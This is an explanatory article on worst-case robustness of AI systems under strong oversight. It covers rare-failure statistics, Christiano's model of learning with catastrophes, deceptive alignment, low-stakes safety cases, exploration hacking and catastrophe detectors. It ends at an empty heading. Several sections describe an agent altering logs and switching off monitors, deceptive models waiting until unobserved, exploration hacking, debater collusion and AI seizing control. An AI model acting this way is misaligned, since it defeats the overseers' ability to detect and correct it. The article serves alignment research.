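# Worst-case robustness of AI systems under strong human or AI oversight

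## What worst-case robustness means when the overseer is good

An AI system is worst-case robust if it behaves acceptably on every input it could meet, including very rare inputs and inputs that an attacker has designed to make it fail. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, often study worst-case robustness under the generous assumption that a strong overseer is available. The overseer may be a person, another AI system or a team of both, and it is strong if it can correctly judge any single action it examines. It may still be far too slow or expensive to examine every action once the system is in use.

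A software agent working on a company's files might carry out thousands of operations an hour. An engineer who examined any one of them for ten minutes would know whether it was a mistake, but engineers would examine only a handful, and an operation that deletes the production database takes only a second. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal et al., 2026) lists a deleted production database, stolen data and irreversible payments among the possible results of a single rare agent run.

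### Training, deployment and two standards of performance

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) outlines the two stages in which developers usually build a chatbot. In pre-training, they adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. In post-training, they adjust the weights further so that the model gives good answers. They can do this with examples of ideal answers or with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a grader scores it, and the training program shifts the weights towards whatever scores well. Deployment begins when the developers release the system and people start to rely on it.

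Training targets what *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls the expected loss, the mean penalty over the inputs that training supplies. If L(x) is the penalty a system incurs on an input x, average-case performance concerns the mean of L(x) over inputs drawn from a distribution D, which specifies how often each kind of input occurs. Worst-case robustness concerns the largest value of L(x) over every input the system could meet, however rarely D produces it.

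The average-case and worst-case standards can rank systems in opposite orders. Suppose one system makes a small error, with a penalty of 1, on one input in a hundred. A second makes no small errors, but on one input in a billion it does something irreversible, with a penalty of a million. The second has the lower average loss, 0.001 against 0.01, but the first has the less harmful worst case. The average may be the right standard for a spelling checker. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, accept the average-case standard where no single action is catastrophic and call for avoiding worst-case failures where one could be.

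### A fault on one input in a billion

Even extensive testing can miss rare failures. Suppose a model fails on one input in a billion, so that the probability of failure per input is p = 10⁻⁹. Testers try n = 10⁸ inputs, drawn independently from the same distribution as the inputs that users will later supply. All n tests pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−0.1), or about 90.5%, so the testers have only a 9.5% chance of seeing a failure.

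The developers then release the model, and people use it a hundred billion times. Multiplying the number of uses by p gives an expected hundred failures. The chance of no failures is about e^(−100), which is effectively zero.

If a hundred million independent tests produce no failures, the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about three in a hundred million. A rate just under that limit would still produce about three thousand failures over the hundred billion uses. To have a 95% chance of exposing the one-in-a-billion fault, they would need about three billion tests, each with a verdict from the overseer. One person giving a verdict every minute without a break would take roughly 5,700 years.

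These volumes are realistic. Chatterji and colleagues counted 2,627 million messages a day to the consumer versions of ChatGPT in June 2025. At that rate, a hundred billion messages take 38 days. According to OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence*, the company's models had more than one billion active users by July 2026. But a hundred million tests is far more than usual. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) put the usual evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries.

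The expected count of a hundred failures requires only that each use fails with probability p on average, but the 9.5% also depends on the tests being independent. If the testers wrote their inputs from a few templates, a hundred million tests may explore little more than a few thousand would, and the chance of finding the fault shrinks. Failures in use can also cluster. A prompt that thousands of people copy from one another works for all of them or for none, and an attacker who has found the failing input can send it as often as he likes.

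In real models, failures depend on chance in two ways. Users' inputs vary, and most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a harmless answer a thousand times and a harmful one the next. Jones and colleagues therefore give each query its own probability pᵢ of producing the unwanted behaviour. The chance of at least one failure over n queries is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and the few queries with the highest pᵢ often account for much of the risk. The result also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), which also multiplies query volume by failure rate, compares a strict definition that covers only harmful answers with wider ones that add other non-refusals and gibberish.

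The remaining failures are rare partly because developers have made them so. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman et al., 2026) notes that many freshly trained language models produce undesirable outputs frequently. Post-training and other guardrails then make these outputs improbable. This is progress, but it also means that a test of ordinary size will almost never find the failures that remain.

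The calculation so far has assumed that tests and uses come from the same distribution. Often they do not, which researchers call distribution shift. It can happen without anyone intending it, because people bring a system new tasks or the world changes after training ends. It can also be deliberate, as with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around a model's safety training. A trial release to a small group of users gives developers more realistic inputs to test on, though Jones and colleagues note that it cannot account for changes over time. Under distribution shift, the one-in-a-billion figure applies only to the tests. The rate in use could be one in a million, and more testing on the old distribution would not reveal it.

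### Learning with catastrophes

If sampling isn't enough, a learner needs another source of information about catastrophes. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a model of such a learner in May 2016 and reposted it on LessWrong in 2019 as *Learning with catastrophes*. He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

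The model starts from ordinary reinforcement learning. The AI system is an agent that interacts with an environment over a sequence of episodes. Each episode yields a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the agent observed and did. An episode can be as long as a car journey or as short as one question and its answer.

Christiano adds a catastrophe detector to this, which he calls an oracle. During training, the developers can submit any transcript and learn whether it is catastrophic, as if a quality analyst had read it and given a verdict. They can also invent a situation, run the agent on it and submit the result, so training can begin before the agent has taken its first real action. Christiano's proposed training method relies on this, because it searches for catastrophic transcripts in advance and trains the agent on them. The overseer is available only during training, because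 an agent acting in the world has no time to wait for the analyst's verdict.

A learner fails outright if it produces even one catastrophic transcript in real interaction. Christiano therefore measures an algorithm by its probability of causing a catastrophe and, separately, by its total reward if no catastrophe occurs. No amount of reward can make up for a catastrophe under this measure, whereas in the example of the two systems above, the irreversible act was averaged in with other errors, so fewer spelling mistakes could outweigh it. Reinforcement learning usually aims to match the best policy in some class, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Christiano aims to match the best of the policies in that class that never make a catastrophic decision, which may get less reward.

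He also describes a batch version, which is closer to how developers build today's systems. The learner first goes through many training episodes, in which catastrophes carry no penalty. Only its later performance counts, again measured by its reward and its probability of catastrophe.

Much then depends on which transcripts the detector classifies as catastrophic. Christiano gives two conditions for such a transcript. The agent must have made a catastrophically bad decision, and its observations must be plausible, in the sense that people have a right to expect the agent to handle them. The second condition keeps the standard achievable. If a street in an invented transcript rearranges itself between camera frames, a crash there is little evidence about the car's fitness for real streets.

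Christiano wanted a model to earn a high reward on average and behave safely in every case, and he combines these two requirements again in his later work. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a 2019 post by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, adopts Christiano's notion of acceptability, under which people can be content with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average.

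### Judging decisions rather than outcomes

Christiano's model also assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, no matter what nature does. Without such policies, the learner would have nothing to find. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Christiano's post that this assumption is stronger than it looks. Suppose the environment can do anything a computer could simulate, and the detector looks only at what the agent observes. Then for any observation the detector would label catastrophic, some environment produces it whatever the agent does. For example, a lorry could ram the agent's waiting car from behind and push it into a pedestrian. Every policy therefore meets a catastrophe in some environment, so none satisfies the assumption.

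Shah suggested fixing this by either limiting what the environment could do or having the detector take the agent's actions into account. He suspected that the second option would amount to asking whether one could have known that the actions in the transcript would cause something bad. Under that test, the driver of the rammed car is not at fault, and a policy that never makes catastrophic decisions may exist after all.

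The commenter rmoehn replied that Christiano had already covered this, since his detector receives both observations and actions and his first condition concerns a bad decision. Shah answered that he knew this but was asking what must be true of the detector in practice. The detector has to decide whether the agent can be held accountable for what happened. Shah thought the post should have flagged this as a requirement, and rmoehn agreed.

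The goal is a system that never makes a catastrophic decision, which Shah called "robust corrigibility". Corrigibility is the disposition of a system to stay under its overseers' control and to help them correct it. Never making a catastrophic decision is a narrower task than preventing every catastrophe, whatever its cause. As rmoehn observed, a system with the broader task would have reason to put resources into foreseeing disasters and building defences against them, at the expense of its actual work. The narrower task makes the overseer's job harder, because the overseer has to judge decisions rather than outcomes. It is much easier to see that a pedestrian is hurt than to tell whether a self-driving car should have braked a second earlier, given what its sensors had registered.

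### Malign and benign failures

In 2018 Christiano narrowed the goal again by asking which kind of failure is most important to exclude. A benign failure comes from incompetence or confusion. For example, the file agent might meet an unfamiliar backup system, mistake the live database for an old copy and delete it. In a malign failure, the system still acts competently but pursues an end that its overseers do not want. For example, if training left the agent with the aim of having its tasks marked as complete, it might alter the log that records an unfinished task and switch off the monitor that would have raised an alarm.

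Benign and malign failures can both do great damage. Christiano acknowledged that benign failures, like human incompetence, may even threaten human survival when the stakes are high enough. But he compared them to security holes, which create openings for accident or attack without pushing the world steadily in any one direction. Malign failures push it toward whatever goals AI systems tend to pursue when they fail, to the detriment of humans. He thought eliminating benign failures in the worst case was neither necessary nor possible, whereas malign failures seemed to him less likely and possibly avoidable. A system free of malign failures can therefore still fall well short of behaving acceptably on every input.

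Christiano admitted that the line between benign and malign failures is not always crisp. For example, a system might predict a person's preferences and then search all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A slight error in the prediction looks like incompetence, but the search will exploit that error and may settle on a strategy the person would hate. A benign mistake in the prediction then becomes a malign failure in the search. Christiano hoped the line would be sharper for systems that aim at corrigibility rather than the best possible outcome, but he called this hope highly speculative.

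The distinction also resolved a doubt about whether training against catastrophes is necessary. Shah had suggested in his comment that even a corrigible agent of low ability would know enough to avoid catastrophic behaviour in practice. Wei Dai replied that worst-case training may be what makes an agent corrigible. Without it, developers could produce an agent that looks corrigible on the training distribution but does something malign after deployment. Shah accepted the point.

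### Deceptive alignment

A system could look right throughout training and turn malign afterwards. This might happen simply because it meets an unfamiliar input on which its learned aim and the intended one lead to different behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes a more troubling route, which it calls deceptive alignment and presents as hypothetical. A trained system may itself pursue an objective, and that objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on. Such a system is deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training because it expects good behaviour to serve its own objective later.

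In one toy example, a robot moves on a three-by-three grid. The developers want it to reach corner A, but its objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. There are two training runs and three deployment runs. If the robot goes to B in training, the developers modify it to go to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, they leave it unchanged, and it can go to B in all three deployment runs. A robot that knows these rules therefore does better by its own objective if it goes to A during training, and an overseer who judged both training runs without error would find nothing wrong with either.

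Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for this to happen. First, the system's objective must extend across the updates that training makes to it. If it cares only about the present run, it gains nothing by waiting and goes straight to B. Second, it must be able to recognize that training selects it for some objective and have some idea of what that objective is. It could learn this from training or from material it reads in its work. A system that forecasts technology shares, for example, might receive data about how developers train AI. Third, it must expect the threat of modification to end, either because training will stop or because the system can end the threat itself. Hubinger and colleagues treat whether these conditions are possible and whether they are likely as separate questions.

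The third condition concerns what the system expects, which may be wrong. A robot that mistook the second training run for the first run of deployment would go to B while its developers could still correct it. A robot that judged its situation accurately would fail only when they could no longer do so.

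## Why good oversight is not enough, and why the problem is studied separately

A strong overseer could prevent every catastrophe by judging each action before the system carries it out, but this is too slow and expensive for a busy agent. Developers therefore check everything quickly and only a little of it thoroughly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes such an arrangement at OpenAI. Automatic classifiers read the model's internal activity at every word or word fragment it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation being monitored. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. That may be soon enough to interrupt a long intrusion, but not to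 stop an agent from deleting a production database, which can take only a second.

If the company has a backup, it can restore the database, and the developers can train the agent on its mistake. But training cannot help once a mistake has destroyed what was at stake or people's ability to retrain the system. On Daniel Filan's podcast in 2021, Christiano gave the extreme example of a society that hands most of its work to AI systems and then discovers that they are working against it. By then, the systems may have seized what people would need to give the work to anyone else, and would be able to stop them from reversing the change.

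Deceptive alignment makes this worse, because the system chooses when to fail. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out in 2022 that a deceptively aligned system might look for signs that it is not in training and do something disastrous before the next training update. The one input in a billion on which it fails would then be one that lets it tell the overseer is not watching.

### Where continued training is enough

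In 2021 Christiano described a setting in which developers could safely ignore rare failures. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions, so that only its average behaviour over long periods matters. These periods must be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The system must also be unable to corrupt the training process or seize resources quickly, since either could prevent retraining.

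A system that recommends articles on a news site may perform poorly for a week when an election begins and readers' interests change. The developers then train it on that week's data, and it recovers. They didn't have to foresee the election, and the only harm from the distribution shift was a week of poor recommendations.

Christiano also gave a formal version. Suppose the system makes T decisions. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected value of the outcome if the system produces output y at decision t and behaves as an aligned system would afterwards. Let ρ be the most that the choice of output at any one decision can change this value. Let k be the number of decisions that pass before developers can train the system on what has just happened. The goal is a total value within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned system would achieve, meaning the shortfall grows no faster than ρk√T, up to a constant factor.

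Since Uₜ is defined assuming good behaviour afterwards, ρ measures only the harm that later good behaviour cannot repair. It is tiny for a poor recommendation but large for the deletion of a hospital's only copy of its records.

The definition also makes the total shortfall a sum of the losses at each step. If an aligned system would have produced y*ₜ and the actual system produced yₜ, the loss at step t is Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ). A learner that keeps training as decisions arrive can provably keep such a sum to the order of √T if its loss function is convex, or bowl-shaped. The loss functions of neural networks are not convex. Christiano acknowledged this gap but thought the experiments he knew of were consistent with a similar bound.

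Suppose the constant factor is 1, no decision can do more than £1 of lasting damage, and k is 100. The shortfall is then at most £100,000 over a million decisions, or 10p per decision, and at most £1 million over a hundred million decisions, or 1p per decision, so the average shrinks the longer the system runs. If one decision could destroy £1 billion, the bound after a million decisions would be £100 trillion. A guarantee to lose no more than that is worthless, because the first serious failure could destroy everything there is to lose.

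A low-stakes world can still be dangerous. Christiano imagined one with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days. If people cannot understand the steps, AI systems could still ruin things gradually. His argument also assumes that the training signal is right, so low stakes remove the need for worst-case robustness, but people still have to find a way to judge work they do not understand.

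### Dividing the alignment problem

Redwood Research paired this setting with its opposite, in which oversight is easy but a single action can be catastrophic. The case for studying worst-case robustness separately rests on three premises:

1. Researchers can simplify alignment in two ways. They can assume low stakes and keep oversight difficult, or assume easy oversight and keep the stakes high.
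2. Each simplified problem contains a substantial part of the difficulty of alignment.
3. Techniques that greatly reduce the risk in each simplified setting can be combined to reduce it greatly in the general one.

If these premises hold, researchers can make real progress on alignment by assuming a good overseer and working only on the high-stakes problem. Redwood thought the second was most likely true and called the third a working assumption.

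Christiano divided the problem for a practical reason. Someone who tackles all of alignment at once tends to reject every idea because it doesn't solve everything. Solving one part is progress, and a researcher who gets stuck on a part would probably have got stuck on the whole. He preferred this division to the more familiar one between outer alignment (finding a good objective) and inner alignment (making sure the model robustly pursues it), because it is unclear how good an objective has to be, or on which inputs. Low stakes are also a condition on the world rather than on the AI system, which makes it harder for a proposed solution to assume the difficulty away.

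Christiano spent most of his time on oversight, but he proposed Redwood's first project, which trained a filter to catch injuries in short pieces of fiction. He disclosed that he sat on Redwood's board and might be biased. His argument for the project supposed that the oversight problem had been solved. Developers could then run a model through many simulated situations in which it seemed to have a chance to take control. If it tried, it would do no harm because the situation was simulated, and the overseer would recognize the attempt. Christiano wanted every leading laboratory to have a large department doing this, with years of practice before the models became dangerous.

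The injury filter shared some features with that future task. Recognizing an injury is easy for a language model, but ordinary training still leaves rare failures, and a little unnecessary caution does little harm. Christiano admitted one deep difference, that the filter fails by accident while a deceptively aligned model waits for a chance to misbehave. He guessed that the analogy's limits made the project about half as useful, rather than a hundredth as useful.

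### Whether the two solutions combine

The third premise is harder to defend than the other two, because solving the high-stakes problem requires more of the overseer. In the low-stakes setting, the overseer has to be right about decisions that arise in practice. Searching for catastrophic behaviour involves deliberately creating strange situations, and the overseer has to be right about those as well. Christiano expected that if the testing departments did everything well, the most likely remaining failure would be a deceptive model, much smarter than the testers and their AI helpers, that could cause harm too subtle for them to notice.

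*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether alignment techniques fail independently or together. If two independent safeguards each miss one dangerous act in a thousand, only one in a million gets past both. Oversight and adversarial search cannot offer this protection if they rely on the same overseer's judgments, because when the overseer mistakes a dangerous act for a harmless one, a search that finds the act will also count it as harmless.

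In his 2018 proposals, Christiano wanted to build the overseer itself out of AI, by combining many calls to a trained model so that together they judged better than one call could. A commenter raised a different objection, that such an overseer would have only an average-case guarantee, so it might detect malign behaviour in nearly every model it checked and miss it in the one that mattered. Christiano replied that about half of the overseer's training tasks would consist of checking the current model, again and again as that model changed, so an overseer that kept failing at this could not be doing well on average.

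The commenter answered that an overseer could be right about most versions of the model and still let a malign one through. Christiano suggested freezing a version that seemed acceptable and checking it for much longer. This helps if the overseer could find the fault given more time. He agreed that anyone proposing such a method would have to argue separately that the overseer's job was not too hard.

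Another critic doubted that good average performance and the absence of catastrophes add up to what people want. The critic wrote the two aims as a single score for a policy π:

V(π) = E[f(o, a)] − maxₒ c(o, π(o))

Here o is an observation, a is the action the policy chooses, f measures performance and c measures how catastrophic the policy's behaviour is. The first term is an average over observations and the second is the worst case. But the value of some work depends on how its parts fit together. One wrong character can crash a program, but the same error matters much less if the program is already broken. If people used AI for something as large as preventing a nuclear war, many small errors in the same direction could end in disaster even if no single decision looked catastrophic.

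Christiano replied that the overseer should grade each decision by its marginal effect, and that any decision-maker faces similar difficulties. He was trying only to exclude failures of alignment, not to guarantee the best possible policy. This is a reasonable defence of the division, but it relies on the overseer to notice small errors that accumulate. Assuming a strong overseer for single actions does not solve that problem.

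### The dispute over feasibility

Christiano thought worst-case performance was one of the most likely reasons that prosaic alignment, the alignment of systems built with present methods, might be impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was much more pessimistic, and they argued about why in 2018.

Yudkowsky doubted that training a model for some behaviour produces exactly that behaviour. He expected the model to mostly conform, except on what he called "weird squiggles", inputs that look ordinary but make it depart from what people intended. Adversarial examples, such as images with tiny changes that make a classifier mislabel them, reveal squiggles in existing networks. A powerful system would also run into squiggles on its own, because it searches for effective plans, which are unusual. Yudkowsky did not think any realistic amount of computing power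 would remove the squiggles.

He offered generative adversarial networks as a historical test. In this method, one network produces imitations of real data and another tries to tell the imitations from the real data. He argued that if training reliably produced what people asked for, the method would have worked at the first attempt and become stable within six months. Christiano answered that its inventor, Ian Goodfellow, had it working on the night he thought of it, and that its instabilities were the kind one would expect from theory. Christiano didn't mind if alignment needed a lot of tinkering, as long as the work didn't grow in proportion to the cost of the AI and could be done alongside the AI's development.

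Christiano's main reply was that avoiding malign action is an "easy" property. He agreed that models can perform badly on unfamiliar inputs, but developers can usually retrain them. The dangerous exception is a model that fails by dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it. A model can avoid this failure without reproducing every detail of what people want, because it only has to avoid actions that are well optimized to break the training process. Christiano thought that a large space of models might satisfy this condition on every input, and that developers could keep improving performance within that space.

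Such models could also keep a wide margin of safety by being very conservative about anything irreversible. For this to work, the margin must not make the intended task much harder, and developers must be able to distinguish a model that keeps this margin from one that would fail catastrophically in some situation. A strong overseer is not enough to meet the second condition, because it can judge every action it sees and still not know what the model would do in an untested situation.

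Yudkowsky also questioned whether corrigibility was easy to learn. He thought it probably had a fairly simple core, simpler than the whole of human values, but that deference was unnatural for a capable mind. He compared it to a superintelligence that believes 51 is prime, reasons well about everything else and never corrects the mistake. Such a mind may be possible, but people would be unlikely to produce it by labelling examples of what would follow if 51 were prime.

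Much depends on whether a system can avoid sabotaging its overseers without being fully disposed to defer to them. Christiano's condition is narrower than the corrigibility that Yudkowsky attacked, so the comparison with 51 does not refute it. But Christiano gave a reason for hope, not a method of finding such a model. He put the chance that alignment techniques could scale well at more than one in three and took Yudkowsky to be more than 90% confident that they would not, though neither estimate came from an experiment. He compared techniques that scale well to a cryptography library, which takes work to build but then stays secure against faster computers if its users increase the security settings.

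### A safety case that assumes low stakes

Researchers now use the division when arguing that a particular system is safe. In a safety case, developers give their reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a slightly superhuman agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results.

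The proposed training method is debate. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judge decides who is right, and training rewards the systems accordingly. The safety case then needs four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, in which each is playing its best strategy.
2. Near that equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
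3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a limit ε.
4. The system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

The fourth claim relies on the low-stakes assumption. An error rate limits the number of bad outputs but doesn't measure how bad each one is. If ε is 0.1%, an agent that produces 10,000 outputs may get ten of them wrong, and a misaligned agent could choose the ten where errors do the most damage. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict what the system can do. One copy answers developers' questions but cannot run code. Another does research in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, which might replace one or two weeks of human work. It then sends back a report, and the developers reset the data centre. Buhl and colleagues adopt Christiano's definition of low stakes, including ρ and k, and argue that these restrictions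 plausibly satisfy it.

The first claim faces a problem called exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a strategy during training so that training never reinforces it. A debater might, for example, withhold a good counter-argument that it does not want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues therefore require an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the models are not passing up high rewards. One of their ideas is to hold one debater fixed and train its opponent further against it. If the fixed debater's reward does not fall much, they would count this as evidence that it was not exploration hacking. They say they do not yet know how to obtain a robust guarantee.

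*Exploration Hacking* (2026) has since given this concern some experimental support. It showed that models can resist training in this way when developers are trying to bring out their capabilities. The models often wrote out their plans in their visible reasoning, where simple monitors could catch them. The paper also warns that several misaligned models could collude in a debate by not raising valid counter-arguments to a dangerous claim.

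Buhl and colleagues look to stronger exploration guarantees to extend the safety case to high stakes. If developers could find the "bad contexts" in which a model would answer differently, they might be able to make it robust as well as honest on average. But finding those contexts is much the same problem as finding the rare inputs on which a model fails, so the extension still needs a solution to the high-stakes half of the problem. Buhl and colleagues do not think their sketch can currently support a strong argument for alignment even in the low-stakes setting.

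Later work on debate has made more progress on oversight. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that when another AI supplies the feedback, debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading. The paper leaves scheming and deception to future research.

### Safety cases for training itself

Developers can treat training and testing as low-stakes only if the model's mistakes stay inside the test environment. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from a July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face that developers should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment)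 as their only form of containment.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation amount to a safety case, but acknowledges how hard it would be to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also compares frontier AI safety cases with practice in safety-critical industries, using deceptive alignment as a case study.

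The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups the proposed safeguards into alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, strengthen sandboxes by having models attack them, and set up alerts that can pause a run automatically. They would also track whether models recognize that they are being tested, and block runs that exceed a set threshold. In terms of Christiano's bound, containment lowers ρ, the damage one decision can do, and monitoring shortens the time in which bad decisions can accumulate, but neither makes the model itself worst-case robust.

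IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under the proposal, several senior managers would also review each safety case and any of them could veto the training run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought that full implementation would be far better than existing practice but did not know whether it would be enough.

The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, where it is harder to keep the stakes low. By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases internally. It said it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during research it depended heavily on sandboxing and other security measures. As models gain broader access in deployment, alignment and system-level controls have to prevent more of the harm. A useful agent needs access to real files, accounts and networks, and each addition can increase the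 damage a single bad action can do.

Greater capability may also make oversight less effective. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders proposed in late 2026 that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed capability thresholds. They want the criteria for the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as capabilities grow.

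## The overseer as a detector of catastrophes

Developers need a way to identify catastrophic actions before they can search for them or train a model to avoid them. In Christiano's proposals, the overseer identifies these actions. He believed that methods for preventing rare disasters were much more likely to work if the overseer was significantly smarter than the model being trained. A smarter overseer could realistically recognize a malign failure from an input and the model's output. He suspected that earlier researchers had been so pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined models much smarter than their overseers.

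### Keeping the overseer ahead of the model

AI models improve faster than people do, so a human overseer would eventually fall behind. Christiano proposes to keep the overseer ahead through amplification, which combines many calls to a trained model. Suppose a model answers a question in one second, and its developers want to know whether a change to a power station's control software is safe. One copy of the model splits the question into parts, other copies each examine one part of the code, and another copy combines their findings. If the developers can wait a day, they have time for 86,400 calls in sequence and many more in parallel.

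A day is too long to wait for most answers, so the developers train a new model to reproduce the slow system's answers quickly, a step called distillation. Copies of the new model together form the next overseer, which is again slower and stronger than any single copy. If every round preserves good behaviour, the overseer can always put more thought into an action than the model that proposed it.

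*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a critique that includes Christiano's replies, objects that this leaves too much open. The replies seemed to settle one question but make another problem worse, and the critic could not see one concrete setup in which the whole scheme would work.

### What the model knows about its own action

An overseer can be smarter than a model and still lack a fact that the model has. Christiano uses the term "informed oversight" for the problem of finding out everything an agent knows about how good its proposed action is. In his earlier example, an overseer wants to train a system to make original art but can't tell originality from plagiarism. If the system copies a poem from an obscure magazine in its training data, even a brilliant critic who has never read the magazine will see only a good poem. In his later example, an agent defends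 a computer network, and the overseer may observe everything the agent observes without understanding what the agent has understood about an attack.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* formalizes the problem with a strong agent B that oversees a weaker agent A. A receives a reward B(y) for taking an action y, but B's actual goal is to maximize U(y). Maximizing the reward is equivalent to maximizing U only if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, meaning roughly that A cannot predict which way B's estimate is wrong. If A can predict that B will give copied poems nine out of ten when they deserve two, A maximizes its reward by copying. B can be much smarter than A overall and still make errors that A can predict.

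The overseer needs to know the facts encoded in the model, but does not have to understand everything about how the model works. A statistician who has run a linear regression probably knows every fact encoded in it, even though they could not have chosen the coefficients by hand. Nobody yet has a general way to extract such facts from a large neural network.

*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* suggests relying on a detector even if it misses most forbidden actions. The developers set the penalty in inverse proportion to the chance of detection, a principle from Jeremy Bentham's writing on punishment. Suppose a forbidden action earns an extra reward of 1 and the detector catches it one time in a thousand. A penalty of 2,000 then gives the action an expected reward of about −1, so an agent that knows the action is forbidden does better to avoid it. No penalty is large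 enough if the chance of detection is zero. And if the detector flags one harmless action in a thousand, harmless actions carry the same expected penalty.

### Building a detector from a weaker model

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, faces both difficulties in its plan for a catastrophe detector. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses the example of a powerful AI engineering assistant that must never suggest an action that causes large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. ARC defines catastrophe more narrowly than Christiano did in 2016, and counts a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as undesirable but not catastrophic.

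The detector needs a reasonable chance of catching every kind of catastrophe the assistant might propose. It must also be possible to find a useful assistant that almost never triggers it. ARC does not know how to build a detector with both properties. Its default plan is to have a weaker AI system that people trust examine the stronger one's proposals, with four advantages to make up for its weakness:

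- It gets more time to think than the stronger system, so it can go through each part of a proposal in detail.
- It can question the stronger system about the purpose of each part and check the answers for inconsistencies.
- It can run its own experiments to test the stronger system's claims and look for side effects.
- It can be conservative and flag any part it does not understand as potentially catastrophic.

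For example, if the assistant proposes a new chemical plant, the weaker model might spend a week studying the drawings, investigate why one valve has no backup, and simulate what happens if that valve sticks. ARC would use the detector in training but assumes that screening every output after training would take too many resources. In an emergency, blocking an output could be catastrophic if there were no safe alternative.

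The detector could still miss catastrophes, because an assistant much smarter than the weaker model might propose something disastrous that the weaker model does not recognize. ARC's plan can tolerate a detector that catches such proposals only occasionally. Catastrophic actions are so complex that a benign assistant is very unlikely to produce one by accident, whereas a deceptive one sometimes does so on purpose. Suppose a deceptive assistant proposes a catastrophe once in a billion actions and the detector catches one in a hundred of these. The measured rate is then one in a hundred billion, still far above the rate for a benign assistant that proposes one once in a billion billion actions. The plan fails if the detector has no chance of catching some kinds of catastrophe and the assistant knows which, because a deceptive assistant could then propose only those and look benign.

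The weaker model might also fail by raising false alarms, mistaking harmless actions for catastrophes much as image classifiers mislabel adversarial examples. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless action in a million, while a deceptive assistant deliberately proposes a catastrophe once in a billion actions. Over a billion actions, a benign assistant would set off about 1,000 alarms and the deceptive one about 1,001. These counts would typically vary by about 32 (the square root of 1,000) by chance, so they would not reveal which assistant is deceptive.

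Developers would need about four trillion actions before the extra alarms stood out by two standard deviations, even if they knew the exact rate of false alarms. With a perfect detector, about three billion would be enough, as with the one-in-a-billion fault described earlier. In practice, developers would not know the exact rate, because assistants that do slightly different work set off slightly different numbers of false alarms.

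If the developers ran the billion actions, a stronger overseer could examine the 1,001 alarms one by one. But ARC wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding any input that causes one, and such an estimate wouldn't produce a list of alarms to examine. The weaker model's caution makes this worse, because flagging whatever it doesn't understand reduces misses but increases false alarms.

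ARC has not made better detectors a research priority. It thinks it is more likely to fail at estimating small probabilities than at specifying a catastrophe whose probability is worth estimating.

### Training a model against its judge

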